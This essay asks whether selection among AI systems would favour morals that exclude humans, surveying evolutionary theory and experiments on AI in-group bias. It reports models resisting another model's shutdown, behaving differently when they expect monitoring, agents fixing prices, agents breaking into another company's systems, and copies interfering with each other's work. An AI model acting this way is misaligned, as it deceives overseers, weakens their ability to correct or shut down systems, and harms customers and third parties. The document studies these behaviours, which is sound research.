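In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt wrote that love within groups may be the most that humans can achieve, because competition between groups shaped their moral psychology. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell call this kind of view evoconservative, and reject it in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that evolution gave people a flexible response instead of a fixed limit. When people see signs of danger from outsiders, such as violence, disease or a fight over scarce resources, they develop a morality that excludes outsiders. When they live in safety, with institutions that reward cooperation, a more inclusive morality can develop. Some water fleas similarly grow protective spines only if they detect chemicals from a predator.

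This explains how the abolition of slavery, human rights and laws against cruelty to animals could arise among people with the same genes as their ancestors. It also explains why politicians who want to stir up hatred often describe a minority as dangerous or diseased, because a false sign of threat can work as well as a real one.

The evidence in this section fits part of Buchanan and Powell's account. In Belfast, people who felt more threatened did less for the other side, and in the Chinese experiment described earlier, frightening pictures reduced empathy for people of another race. But Romano and colleagues found that neither the rule of law nor disease predicted favouritism, although the account suggests that both should matter. Prosperity did not make people in Belfast more inclusive either, since richer people gave more mainly to their own side.

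Favouritism also appears without any threat, as among Tajfel's schoolboys. This doesn't refute Buchanan and Powell, because an inclusive morality doesn't require people to like everyone equally. Someone can leave all her money to her children and still think it wrong to enslave a foreigner. Buchanan and Powell's claim concerns who has basic moral standing, while most experiments on favouritism measure something much milder, such as who gets a few extra coins. Haidt's view of love and Buchanan and Powell's view of rights may therefore both be right.

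The other explanations of inclusion don't easily account for concern for animals. A cow can't return a favour, join an alliance or take revenge, so campaigners for cruelty laws gained nothing from the animals, although they may have improved their reputation with other people. People have shown animals the most concern where it required the least sacrifice, and the countries that passed those laws still contribute to the more than 80 billion land animals killed for food each year.

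## Would selection among AI systems favour morals that exclude humans?

Selection among AI systems could favour morals that exclude humans, but models of human evolution give better reason to expect loyalty between AIs than hostility toward people. Copies of one AI model can be so alike that selection would easily sustain their sacrifices for one another. Hostility toward humans would spread only if conflict with humans helped AI systems get copied, and at present people decide which systems to copy. Researchers have begun to evolve AI agents in simulations, but mostly in competition with one another, with no human participants.

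### The argument that it would

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks gives the fullest version of the argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. None of this requires genes, and Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet all three. Companies and armies will want different agents for different jobs. Developers reuse code, data and training environments, so even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors. Users adopt the products that work best, and competitors copy them.

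Hendrycks calls an AI selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at the expense of others, whatever its motive. In one of his examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while less scrupulous ones tell theirs not to get caught. The second kind of agent can do everything the first can and a little more, so it tends to earn more, and other companies copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, gives a subtler example in which an AI helps people build more intelligent systems that are harder to understand, so the people get what they wanted but lose some control.

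Hendrycks accepts that evolution made people cooperate, but argues that the same mechanisms would not lead AIs to cooperate with people.

| Mechanism | Why it made people help | Why it might leave humans out |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity and reputation | Helpers receive help later | Very capable AIs would gain little from human help |
| Kin selection | Relatives share the helper's genes | AIs have far more in common with each other than with people |
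| Group selection | Groups of helpers replace other groups | Groups made up only of AIs would beat mixed ones |

He adds that people are more closely related to cows than to AIs, and would not want AIs to treat them the way people treat cows. He also does not rely on moral reasoning of the kind Singer described. It would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. An AI that set out to maximise pleasure might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with machines.

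Humans could also lose out even if no AI favoured its own kind. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that ordinary incentives could slowly erode people's influence over the economy and other systems they depend on, without any openly hostile AI. In Böhm and colleagues' formula, the weight g on outsiders' payoffs would be 0, not negative. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such accounts and notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

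### Which group would an AI belong to?

In the models of human evolution, a group is a set of individuals who win or lose together and can be replaced by another group. AI systems could form such groups in several ways.

| Possible group | What its members share | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|
| All copies of one model | The same trained network, and more copies if the model sells | Other models, and people |
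| All the models of one company | A developer and much of their training | Other companies' models, and people |
| A company with its human staff | Revenue, and the risk of closure | Rival companies, with their people and AIs |

An AI model's closest relatives are its own copies, but copies often work for people with opposing interests. One copy might negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller. If the buyer's copy favours the seller's copy, the buyer pays too much and may switch to another model. Loyalty between copies would therefore slow the model's spread if customers noticed it.

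Hendrycks expects a broader boundary, with AIs treating one another as a single group and competing with people. Group selection can't easily produce that boundary, because it needs many groups that differ and replace one another, and all AIs and all humans would make only two. His argument works better for companies, because there are many of them. If human staff slow a company down, companies with fewer people will outgrow the rest. Hendrycks compares a mixed group to a jury of adults and toddlers. This competition would remove people from the winning groups without making anyone hostile to them.

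The reply is that people may keep adding something that AIs lack. Companies that kept both people and AIs would then do best, and the loyalty that spread within them could cover human colleagues. Hendrycks accepts this condition but doubts that it will last. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the biologist Paul Rainey and his colleague Hochberg argue that humans and AI could one day function as a single "evolutionary individual", as two microbes did when they fused to form the first complex cells. This idea is speculative, and the union need not be equal, since one of those microbes survives only as a part of the other's cells.

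Loyalty to a company would also leave out most of humanity. An AI devoted to its human colleagues could still treat a rival's staff as outsiders, and the division would then be between companies rather than between AIs and people.

### Sacrifice among copies

How much an AI would sacrifice for its group depends on how much more alike the group's members are to each other than to members of other groups. In Bowles's model, the largest sacrifice that selection can favour, ignoring the altruist's own return, is proportional to F_ST / (1 − F_ST). The table compares a typical figure for foragers with an invented one for groups of near-identical copies. It is only an illustration, and it uses the Murngin values for the rate of decisive conflict and the effect of altruists on winning.

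| Groups | F_ST | F_ST / (1 − F_ST) | Highest cost that selection could sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Near-identical copies | 0.9 | 9 | 15 |

An altruist can lose at most all its descendants, which is a loss of 1, so a limit of 15 means that selection would allow any sacrifice. Even if decisive conflicts happened only once in a hundred generations, the limit for the copies would be 0.36.

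The figure of 0.9 assumes that the groups differ from one another. If two rival companies run the same model with the same instructions, their agents are as alike across the companies as within them, so selection between the companies cannot favour one kind of agent over another.

Altruism is also less closely tied to hostility when the members of a group are very alike. In Choi and Bowles's simulation, tolerant altruists died out because groups could expand only through war. A successful AI can spread without war because its owners can run more copies of it. When successful groups can grow, altruism spreads if b × F_ST > c, as in the example of two groups of ten. At an F_ST of 0.9, the benefit need only be about 11% larger than the cost, rather than many times larger as in human groups.

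AIs could therefore become devoted to one another without fighting anyone. Their devotion could still harm people, for instance if one copy had the job of reporting another's misconduct.

### Would conflict with humans pay?

Selection favours hostility only if it also gains something for the group. Bowles's formula includes a term, L, for how much a trait improves a group's chance of winning. If hostility wins the group nothing, L is 0 and so is the limit, however alike the agents are. In the models that produced hostility, the winners took land, mates or the losers' places. The equivalents for AIs would be computing power, electricity and customers, and people control nearly all of these. A group of AIs that seized them would gain only if people could not shut it down.

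Conflict between AIs and people could become more likely if AIs became more capable than people. Groups in Choi and Bowles's simulation fight only when one is stronger, and Hendrycks expects AIs to surpass people in every kind of thinking. But attacking a much weaker opponent requires little sacrifice, as in the forager ambushes that Glowacki describes. If AIs could take resources from people at no risk, selection could favour doing so even among AIs with no loyalty to each other, so parochial altruism would not be needed to explain it.

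Peaceful dealings select against hostility, as they did in the simulation, where hostile people lost the gains from trade. People now supply AI systems with electricity, chips, money and permission to operate. Hendrycks thinks AIs will return favours only while people have something to offer, and points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. If AIs no longer gained from dealing with people, hostility would not put them at a disadvantage, but selection would favour it only if they could also gain by fighting.

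AIs could still gain from cooperating with people even if they did everything better. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still benefits from leaving him the typing, because her time is worth more elsewhere. Similarly, people could stay useful to much abler AIs as long as computing power was scarce. But this would not hold if the land and energy people need were worth more to the AIs than what people supply. Whether people are excluded therefore depends on that comparison as well as on which side is cleverer.

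### Breeding or blind selection?

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions, but they regard those conditions as a bare minimum. A process can meet them and still differ from natural evolution to varying degrees. AI designers make large, deliberate changes instead of waiting for small accidents, and they can partly foresee the effects. Companies also borrow ideas from each other, which mixes the lines of descent.

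Boudry and Friederich therefore think that domestication is a closer comparison, with machines in the place of dogs. This reverses the novelist Samuel Butler's 1863 prediction, which they cite, that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". An essay on Human Progress argues that breeders selected so strictly against aggression that most dog breeds are friendly.

If humans choose which AIs get copied, an AI that helps them is not altruistic in the evolutionary sense, because it gets copied more in return. The comparison with cows is then much weaker, since an AI doesn't need to be related to humans to benefit from helping them. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this arrangement, with AI programs designing their successors but humans deciding which lines receive computing power, at least at first.

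Much of the dispute is about how long people will control the reproduction of AI systems. In a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Boudry agrees with the distinction, writing in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

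They disagree about how urgent the risk is. Szathmáry warns that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that he and his co-authors want humans to have centralised, absolute control over AI reproduction. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless competition between companies is not blind selection and need not produce selfish AIs. They accept, however, that superintelligent AIs reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger.

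Dogs also show the limits of breeding. People bred some of them to guard property, and a guard dog can be gentle with its owner but attack strangers. An army that chose AIs for loyalty could similarly get AIs that are gentle with its own members but attack other people.

Breeders can also get traits they never chose. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran markets of 20 agents that all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their written instructions. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In each of 25 rounds, it did a sum with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a mistake, while the other charged them 1 unit for each token (a word or part of one) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the model rewrote the instructions of one of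 the five most profitable survivors to create a replacement. The agents never learned the payment rules.

In the market that heavily penalised mistakes, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. In the market that heavily penalised writing, the agents wrote about half as much and accuracy fell to 10%, because the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right. Some of the evolved instructions included "Silence is mandatory". Accuracy did not fall in a control group where agents disappeared at random, so rewriting the instructions does not explain the drop by itself. Agents in the second market had to write 100 tokens or fewer to break even, but they still averaged 160 at the end, so selection had probably not finished.

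Nobody in that market checked the answers. Customers who checked would soon drop inaccurate agents, much as breeders reject dogs that bite. Concern for people could disappear as accuracy did if acting on it took time or money and nobody measured it.

### Starting from human morals

Language models learn from human writing, so they start with human ideas of fairness, loyalty and revenge, whereas Choi and Bowles's simulated people began without altruism. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) compares this inheritance to "genetic memory". The agents in its simulations received no instructions about how to behave, yet they cooperated, hoarded and fought. When they had to compete to stay alive, 9 to 14% of their actions were attacks, even under moderate pressure. The attacks stopped when all the agents survived and competed only to reproduce.

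Human writing also contains plenty of hostility toward outsiders, so what AI systems inherit from it is mixed. A good start also helps only if selection preserves it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models types of AI that reproduce at different rates, and concludes that the alignment with human interests people see early on may differ considerably from what selection eventually sustains. Hendrycks points out that millions or billions of AI generations could pass within a human lifetime, but in the 2026 model selection can still take many human generations if the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage.

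### Experiments that evolve AI agents

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether generosity could evolve among language-model agents. Twelve agents met in changing pairs. One agent in each pair could give up some of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. Givers could see how generous the other agent had been to its last partner. After 12 rounds the richest six survived, and six new agents wrote their own strategies after reading the survivors' strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, and they did five runs with each of three models.

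Agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved little, and OpenAI's GPT-4o became less generous. The first generation seems to have mattered a great deal. Its agents gave 50 to 54% of their resources in the three Claude runs that succeeded, and 44 and 47% in the two that failed. Choi and Bowles's simulation had a tipping point, but five runs are too few to establish one here.

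Selection may not have caused all of the change, because new Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than those they had read, and new GPT-4o agents wrote less generous ones. The game had no rival groups, which Vallinder and Hughes suggest adding. They also warn that cooperation between AIs is not always good for people, since agents working for competing companies could fix prices together.

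Other researchers had strategies compete in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the more successful ones left more copies. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) found mostly cooperative outcomes, but GPT-4o could end up aggressive, particularly when most agents started out that way. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeated the test with four newer models and found a bias toward cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt.

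Cooperation fares worse in large groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 people who each used one of three models and told it to be either collective or selfish. Over 2,000 generations, people tended to copy others whose AI had earned more. In the table, welfare runs from 0% (the worst possible total) to 100% (the best).

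| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared pool | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Sharing a renewable resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues suggest that group selection protected cooperation in the small groups, because chance sometimes puts four cooperative agents together and such groups earn more. But agents also lost less by cooperating in a small group, since each got back half of its contribution to the shared pool in a group of four and only a thirty-second in a group of 64. The groups formed at random each time, so agents had no lasting in-group to favour.

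Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are We Moral*, came closer to testing which moral boundary survives. They put eight language-model agents, two of each of four moral types, into a simulated hunter-gatherer society. Selfish agents cared only about themselves, kin-focused agents about their families, reciprocal agents about those who showed similar concern in return, and universal agents about everyone. Children inherited their parents' type. The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps.

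| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Little time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Moral types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was plentiful, kin-focused agents accepted help from universal agents and spent the surplus on their own children, much as the ethnocentric agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model exploited humanitarian ones. Universal agents did best when agents could not see each other's types, because others never mistook them for selfish. Hostility appeared mainly when food was scarce. Kin-focused agents then attacked selfish ones pre-emptively, and selfish agents attacked each other.

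With only four runs in most settings, a difference between two and three survivals means little. Every agent could also hunt and share food, so no type of agent was in the position Hendrycks imagines for humans, who would have nothing left to offer.

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, did include rival groups, but they did not select agents over generations. They based their experiment on Efferson and colleagues' theory that repeated interaction and group competition together produce cooperation. Six copies of a small open model played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without teams, in two teams of three that played only each other, or in two teams with matches both within and between them. The table shows how often they cooperated.

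| Model | No teams | Teams, rivals only | Teams, teammates and rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 22% | 23% | 32% |
| Phi-4 | 21% | 13% | 43% |
| Cogito | 50% | 59% | 55% |

When agents played both teammates and rivals, they cooperated more with their teammates. The gap was largest for Phi-4 and smallest for Cogito, which also did worst on questions about how the game worked. Against rivals alone, Phi-4 cooperated less than it had without teams, Qwen3 cooperated about as much, and Cogito cooperated more.

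The instructions explain much of this favouritism. Tonini and Galke told agents in the last arrangement to aim for the highest group score as well as the highest personal score. Two teammates who cooperated earned 3 points each, or 6 for the team. If one cheated, it earned 5 and the other nothing, and if both cheated, they earned 1 each. Cooperating with a teammate was best for the team, while cheating a rival always earned more than cooperating with it. The agents therefore had a reason to treat the other team worse even if they did not dislike it. All six agents were copies of the same model, but likeness alone did not lead them to act as one group once the teams had opposing goals.

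## Do today's AI models treat humans as outsiders?

Today's AI models readily favour whichever group a task puts them in, but researchers have found little evidence that they see AIs as "us" and people as "them". In the most direct test, AI agents shortchanged a rival group of agents but stopped when the experimenters described that group as human. Models prefer AI-written text and sometimes protect other AIs, but they show no clear preference for their own writing and seem to protect human colleagues about as often. Developers have already replaced most of the models in these experiments, so the newest ones may behave differently.

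### Tajfel's matrices, with AI agents choosing

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted Tajfel's matrices for 64 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In one condition, they divided the agents at random into two equal groups. In the second, they put all 64 agents in one group and told them that the other group consisted entirely of humans. Each agent divided points between two recipients by choosing one of 13 columns, and received none itself.

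The matrix had three versions, which differed in how much an outsider lost when an insider gained. In the table, the insider's points come first, and a lower column number means more favouritism.

| Outsider's loss when an insider gains 2 | Column 1 | Column 7 | Average choice, rival agents | Average choice, rival humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 12 and −21 | 0 and 0 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| 2 points | 18 and 6 | 12 and 12 | 4.2 | 6.7 |
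| 1 point | 19 and −14 | −2 and −2 | 2.8 | 7.0 |

In the middle version, an average column of 4.2 gives an insider about 15 points and an outsider about 9, when each could have had 12. The bias against outsiders who were agents grew over the rounds. When the outsiders were human, the agents chose almost the same columns as when both recipients came from the same group. Wang and colleagues also swapped the two rows of the middle version, and the agents still favoured insiders, so they weren't just drawn to low column numbers.

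The restraint toward humans depended on the agent believing that its counterpart really was human.

In two of the three versions, agents could take points away from an outsider, and they did. In the last version, their average choice was close to column 3, which gives an insider 11 points and takes 10 from an outsider. This may not be hostility, because each version ties the insider's gain to the outsider's loss. The choices therefore can't separate in-group love from out-group hate, and the original intergroup prisoner's dilemma has the same limitation.

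Another problem with the last version is that column 1, which favours an insider, also creates the most points. Its payoffs add up to 5, while those in column 7 add up to −4. An agent could therefore choose column 1 for its total rather than to favour an insider. This can't explain the first version, where agents favoured insiders even though doing so shrank the total.

The agents' roles make the result harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues introduced every agent as a pupil at the same school, and the task instructions called the recipients students. One agent explained that it chose column 1 to reward "my classmate in Group A". The agents may therefore have been imitating schoolchildren with a rival class rather than acting as AIs. The instructions also stated that an agent's own result depended on how others allocated points. An agent that expected insiders to favour it therefore had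 a reason to favour them, much as Yamagishi argued about people.

The experiment gives better evidence about the condition involving humans, where the label "human" was enough to remove a strong bias. But it tested only one small model, and OpenAI has since released several newer generations.

### Favouritism learned from human writing

Wang and colleagues think the agents learned their favouritism from human writing. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this. Hu and colleagues had 77 language models, including versions of GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 2, write sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". A separate program classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

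When 56 models were left to finish sentences about "we" or "they", 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". Human writing from the web showed the same two biases, somewhat less strongly.

| Who wrote the sentences | Increase in the odds that a "we" sentence is positive | Increase in the odds that a "they" sentence is negative |
|---|---|---|
| People, on the web | 68% | 70% |
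| The 56 models | 93% | 115% |
| Three older model families | 86% | 83% |
| The same families after training on partisan tweets | 361% | 550% |

The last two rows come from an experiment in which Hu and colleagues trained the models further on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. Hostility toward "them" rose more than warmth toward "us". When the researchers removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts, a small GPT-2 model trained on the remaining text ended up about as biased as before, or less so. The text a model learns from can therefore greatly raise or lower its bias.

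The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant usually also reduces the bias. *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs* (2026) found much the same in Chinese, although the training narrowed the gap in toxic language less than the gap in positive and negative tone.

The "we" in these sentences is hardly ever a group of AIs. One GPT-2 model wrote about "a group of talented young people", as a person might on a company website. Hu and colleagues therefore show that models reproduce human parochialism, in which both the in-group and the out-group are human. This could become a bias against people only if a model applied the same habit to a "we" made up of AIs.

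### A taste for machine-written text

A model can also disadvantage people without considering group membership. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) each wrote their own versions. The same models then read pairs of descriptions, one written by a person and one by an AI, and chose which item to recommend. Nothing in the text identified the author.

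Laurito and colleagues also had 13 research assistants choose between descriptions, again without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often the humans and the models preferred the AI's version.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
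| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

If the models chose AI text only because it was better, people should have liked it as much as the models did, but for products they clearly liked it less. The human figures are rough because only six human assistants judged each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary. After critics questioned the human texts and the judges, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that experts had typically written the product descriptions and abstracts, which makes it less likely that the models preferred AI text because the human writing was clumsy.

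Some models also tended to choose whichever text came first. GPT-4, for example, chose the first film 73% of the time when it judged its own summaries. Laurito and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, so this tendency pulls a model's score toward 50% and is more likely to hide a real preference than to produce a false one.

The experiment can test loyalty more directly, because the same five models wrote and judged the texts. If a model favoured its own kind in the way that kin selection favours relatives, it should prefer its own writing to any other. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) rebuilt the results from 21,828 choices and compared each model's preference for its own text with the level predicted by its general preference for AI text and the general appeal of its own text. The extra preference was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and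 5.4 for films, none of which differed reliably from zero.

An advantage of five points would almost certainly have shown up in the combined data, but one of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed. An advantage that small would still be tiny compared with the models' shared preference for GPT-4's product descriptions. Every model, including those from rival companies, chose them over the human ones 77 to 95% of the time.

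Models may favour AI-written text because it is familiar. Żatuchin cites research in which AI judges gave higher scores to more predictable text, whoever had written it, and language models write predictable text. Familiarity may also make it easier for people to read pain in faces of their own race. Laurito and colleagues suggest another reason, that AI prose may lack the signs of nationality, class or gender that trigger ordinary social biases. In that case, models would be discriminating against some people more than others.

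Newer models may be less partial than this. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* compared how people and AI judges rated answers about global health, and calculated how much the odds of a higher rating rose when an answer came from the rater's own kind.

| Rater | What counted as its own kind | Odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | Answers by people | 2.65 times |
| Gemini | Answers by Gemini models | 1.66 times |
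| GPT-5 | Answers by the GPT family | 1.23 times |
| GPT-OSS | Answers by its own family | 1.05 times |
| MedGemma | Answers by its own family | 0.79 times |

The people showed the strongest preference for their own group's answers, though the human answers may simply have been better. The comparison is also uneven, because a model that liked all AI text equally would show no preference for its own family. The table therefore can't rule out the shared preference for AI text that Laurito and colleagues found.

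Such a preference could exclude people even if AIs had no loyalty to one another. Laurito and colleagues expect that people who cannot afford a good AI writing assistant would lose sales, jobs or conference places wherever an AI chooses. Customers might not select against this preference, because the person whose application was overlooked is usually not the one paying for the model.

### Asking models what people are worth

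*Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure directly how models value people and AIs. It had models choose between varying quantities of different things, such as lives in various countries or the wellbeing of particular individuals. The researchers used these choices to calculate "exchange rates", meaning how much of one thing a model treats as equal to a given amount of another. OpenAI's GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AI agents above that of some humans. It also valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States.

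These numbers look alarming, but the method can turn a small inconsistency into a large exchange rate. It fits a curve to each good in which value rises with the logarithm of the quantity. If the value of N units is

U = a ln N + b,

then two goods are worth the same when their values of U are equal, and the quantity of the first good that matches the second is

N₁ = exp[(U₂ − b₁) / a₁].

If a₁ is 0.2 and a change of wording raises b₁ by 0.5, the exchange rate changes by a factor of e^2.5, or about 12, though the model's choices may have changed only slightly. The researchers sometimes calculated the rate through a third good, which can add that good's errors. The exchange rates are therefore better evidence that GPT-4o's choices were uneven than that it would sacrifice a given number of people for an AI.

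In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) had seven models rate "a human" and "an AI system" from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, in separate prompts and in both English and Chinese. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B, Qwen3-Next, Gemma 2 2B, Phi-4-mini and Nemotron-Mini. On average, they rated the human about half a point higher.

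The models consistently gave humans higher scores for intrinsic value, the quality closest to moral standing. Most other differences depended on how Tian asked. When models rated each subject alone, neither humans nor AI systems scored higher on trustworthiness. When they rated both in one prompt, along with a dog, a calculator, a corporation and a professional, humans scored higher on trustworthiness and moral judgement. But the human lead in creativity shrank, and in English it was no longer distinguishable from zero. In Chinese, this lead also shrank when the prompt mentioned "a person" instead of humankind.

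The ratings were stable when Tian repeated the questions exactly. The company hosting the models retired all seven within about two months of the first round, but Tian downloaded the same models in September and got nearly the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.98. Rewording a question, however, can change the answer. This is consistent with a model having learned how to respond to particular kinds of question, with no single ranking of humans and AIs behind its answers.

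Both experiments tested what models choose or report in response to prompts, where nobody gains or loses anything. Companies may have trained their models to affirm that humans matter. Tian did not test models from before such training, so the high rating for human worth could come from human writing or from the company's instructions.

### Protecting another AI

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, found that eight models sometimes acted to keep another model from being shut down, and did so more when that model had a record of cooperating with them. The American models were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, and the Chinese models were DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 4.7.

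Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to help shut down another model, called the shutdown "unethical", and argued that the other model deserved an appeals process. This could be the beginning of loyalty among AIs, or it could be an ordinary reluctance to harm a colleague, which a model could have learned from stories and accounts of workplace disputes. The argument for an appeals process fits the second explanation, since people demand appeals when an employer wants to dismiss someone.

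Putting a human in the AI's position separates these explanations, and a team that repeated the experiments in 2026 did this with four models. The team kept the record of past cooperation the same but replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job if the model gave them a low score. The models protected the human and the AI to a similar extent. In a separate check, the models' reports described the human as a person in at least 99.8% of runs, so the models had not confused the two.

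The replication used 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and cooperation record. At that sample size, two rates near 50% must differ by about 20 percentage points to be clearly distinguishable, so the replication could have missed a modest preference for AIs. The comparison with humans also covered only one of the three ways the original experiments told a model about its colleague. Another AI, GPT-4.1 mini, judged some of the results, and the team checked 50 of its judgements by hand.

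Five models again protected cooperative peers more in most scenarios, but the exact numbers were less consistent, and Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original results by more than 20 points. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more often, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect theirs less often.

Even with these limits, this is the best available evidence against a loyalty specific to AIs. A model that gives more protection to a good colleague, human or not, is acting on something closer to reciprocity than to group loyalty, though it still isn't doing what its user asked. The comparison also didn't make any model choose between saving an AI and saving a person, which is where loyalty to one side would be easiest to see.

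### Which "we" does an AI belong to?

People have a body and a continuous memory, so it is fairly clear who "I" refers to. An AI could reasonably use the word for its current conversation, the trained network, the character it plays, or the whole series of models that share its name. The choice affects what counts as a threat. A model that identifies with its network may treat replacement by a newer version as death, while one that identifies with the series may see it as growing older. Experiments in 2026 found that telling a model which of these to identify with could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal.

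An AI's group may be just as easy to change. OpenAI's presentation of a 2026 incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, includes messages in which some agents called themselves a "swarm" and others wrote of "peers" or "other agents". The word "swarm" could encourage agents to act as a unit, or it could be a convenient name for a crowd whose members help each other because they expect help in return.

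Likeness alone does not make AI models loyal to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on the same program. Each was told to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with each other's work.

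Anthropic ran this test 120 times with each of several models. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, and some copies of other models apologised. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one copy shutting the others out or never settled. The copies had conflicting instructions and were not told that their rivals were copies. The results show that sharing a network does not by itself prevent conflict. They do not show whether copies would be kinder to rivals they recognised as copies.

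The same work includes a case in which agents acted together against outsiders, but not out of loyalty. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they could write to each other privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they matched each other's prices through the public listings. Customers would pay more as a result, but each agent cooperated because the others were useful to its own profit, which is also why human companies fix prices.

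Copies can also harm each other by behaving alike. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then cheated at the same moment, which lowered everyone's earnings. Copies that make the same choice can look like allies in one game and enemies in another, when each may be responding separately to the same situation.

### Loyalty, imitation or a test?

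A model might also behave differently because it recognises an experiment. Tajfel's matrices appear in textbooks, and a model that has read about them could favour Group A by repeating the published result. If a model has learned that developers check how it treats people, it could likewise be fair to "humans" because it recognises the test. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that some models behaved differently when they expected monitoring, so good behaviour in an obvious test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

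Whether a model believes a real person is present matters for the same reason. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the "humans" were only a description, and a model that doubts the description may treat them worse than it would treat an actual customer. Outside the laboratory, more and more people send an AI assistant to negotiate, apply or complain for them, and a model dealing with the assistant may fail to recognise that a person is involved. To treat that person fairly, the model would have to take into account that the assistant represents a human.

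The results fit imitation of people better than loyalty to other AIs. Imitation explains why models favour "us" in sentences that concern only people, why extra training on partisan tweets makes them more hostile, and why they protect both human and AI colleagues. Task framing explains much of the rest, since agents with opposed goals fought their own copies and agents with a common interest colluded. If models were loyal to AIs as a group, they would be expected to favour their own writing, spare their copies and protect AIs more than people, but none of these tendencies has appeared reliably.

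Imitation could still be harmful. Human writing is full of groups that favour their own members, so an agent that came to see AIs as its group would already know how such a group behaves. Models also learn from more and more text written by other models, which could make the "we" in their training less human than the one Hu and colleagues measured.
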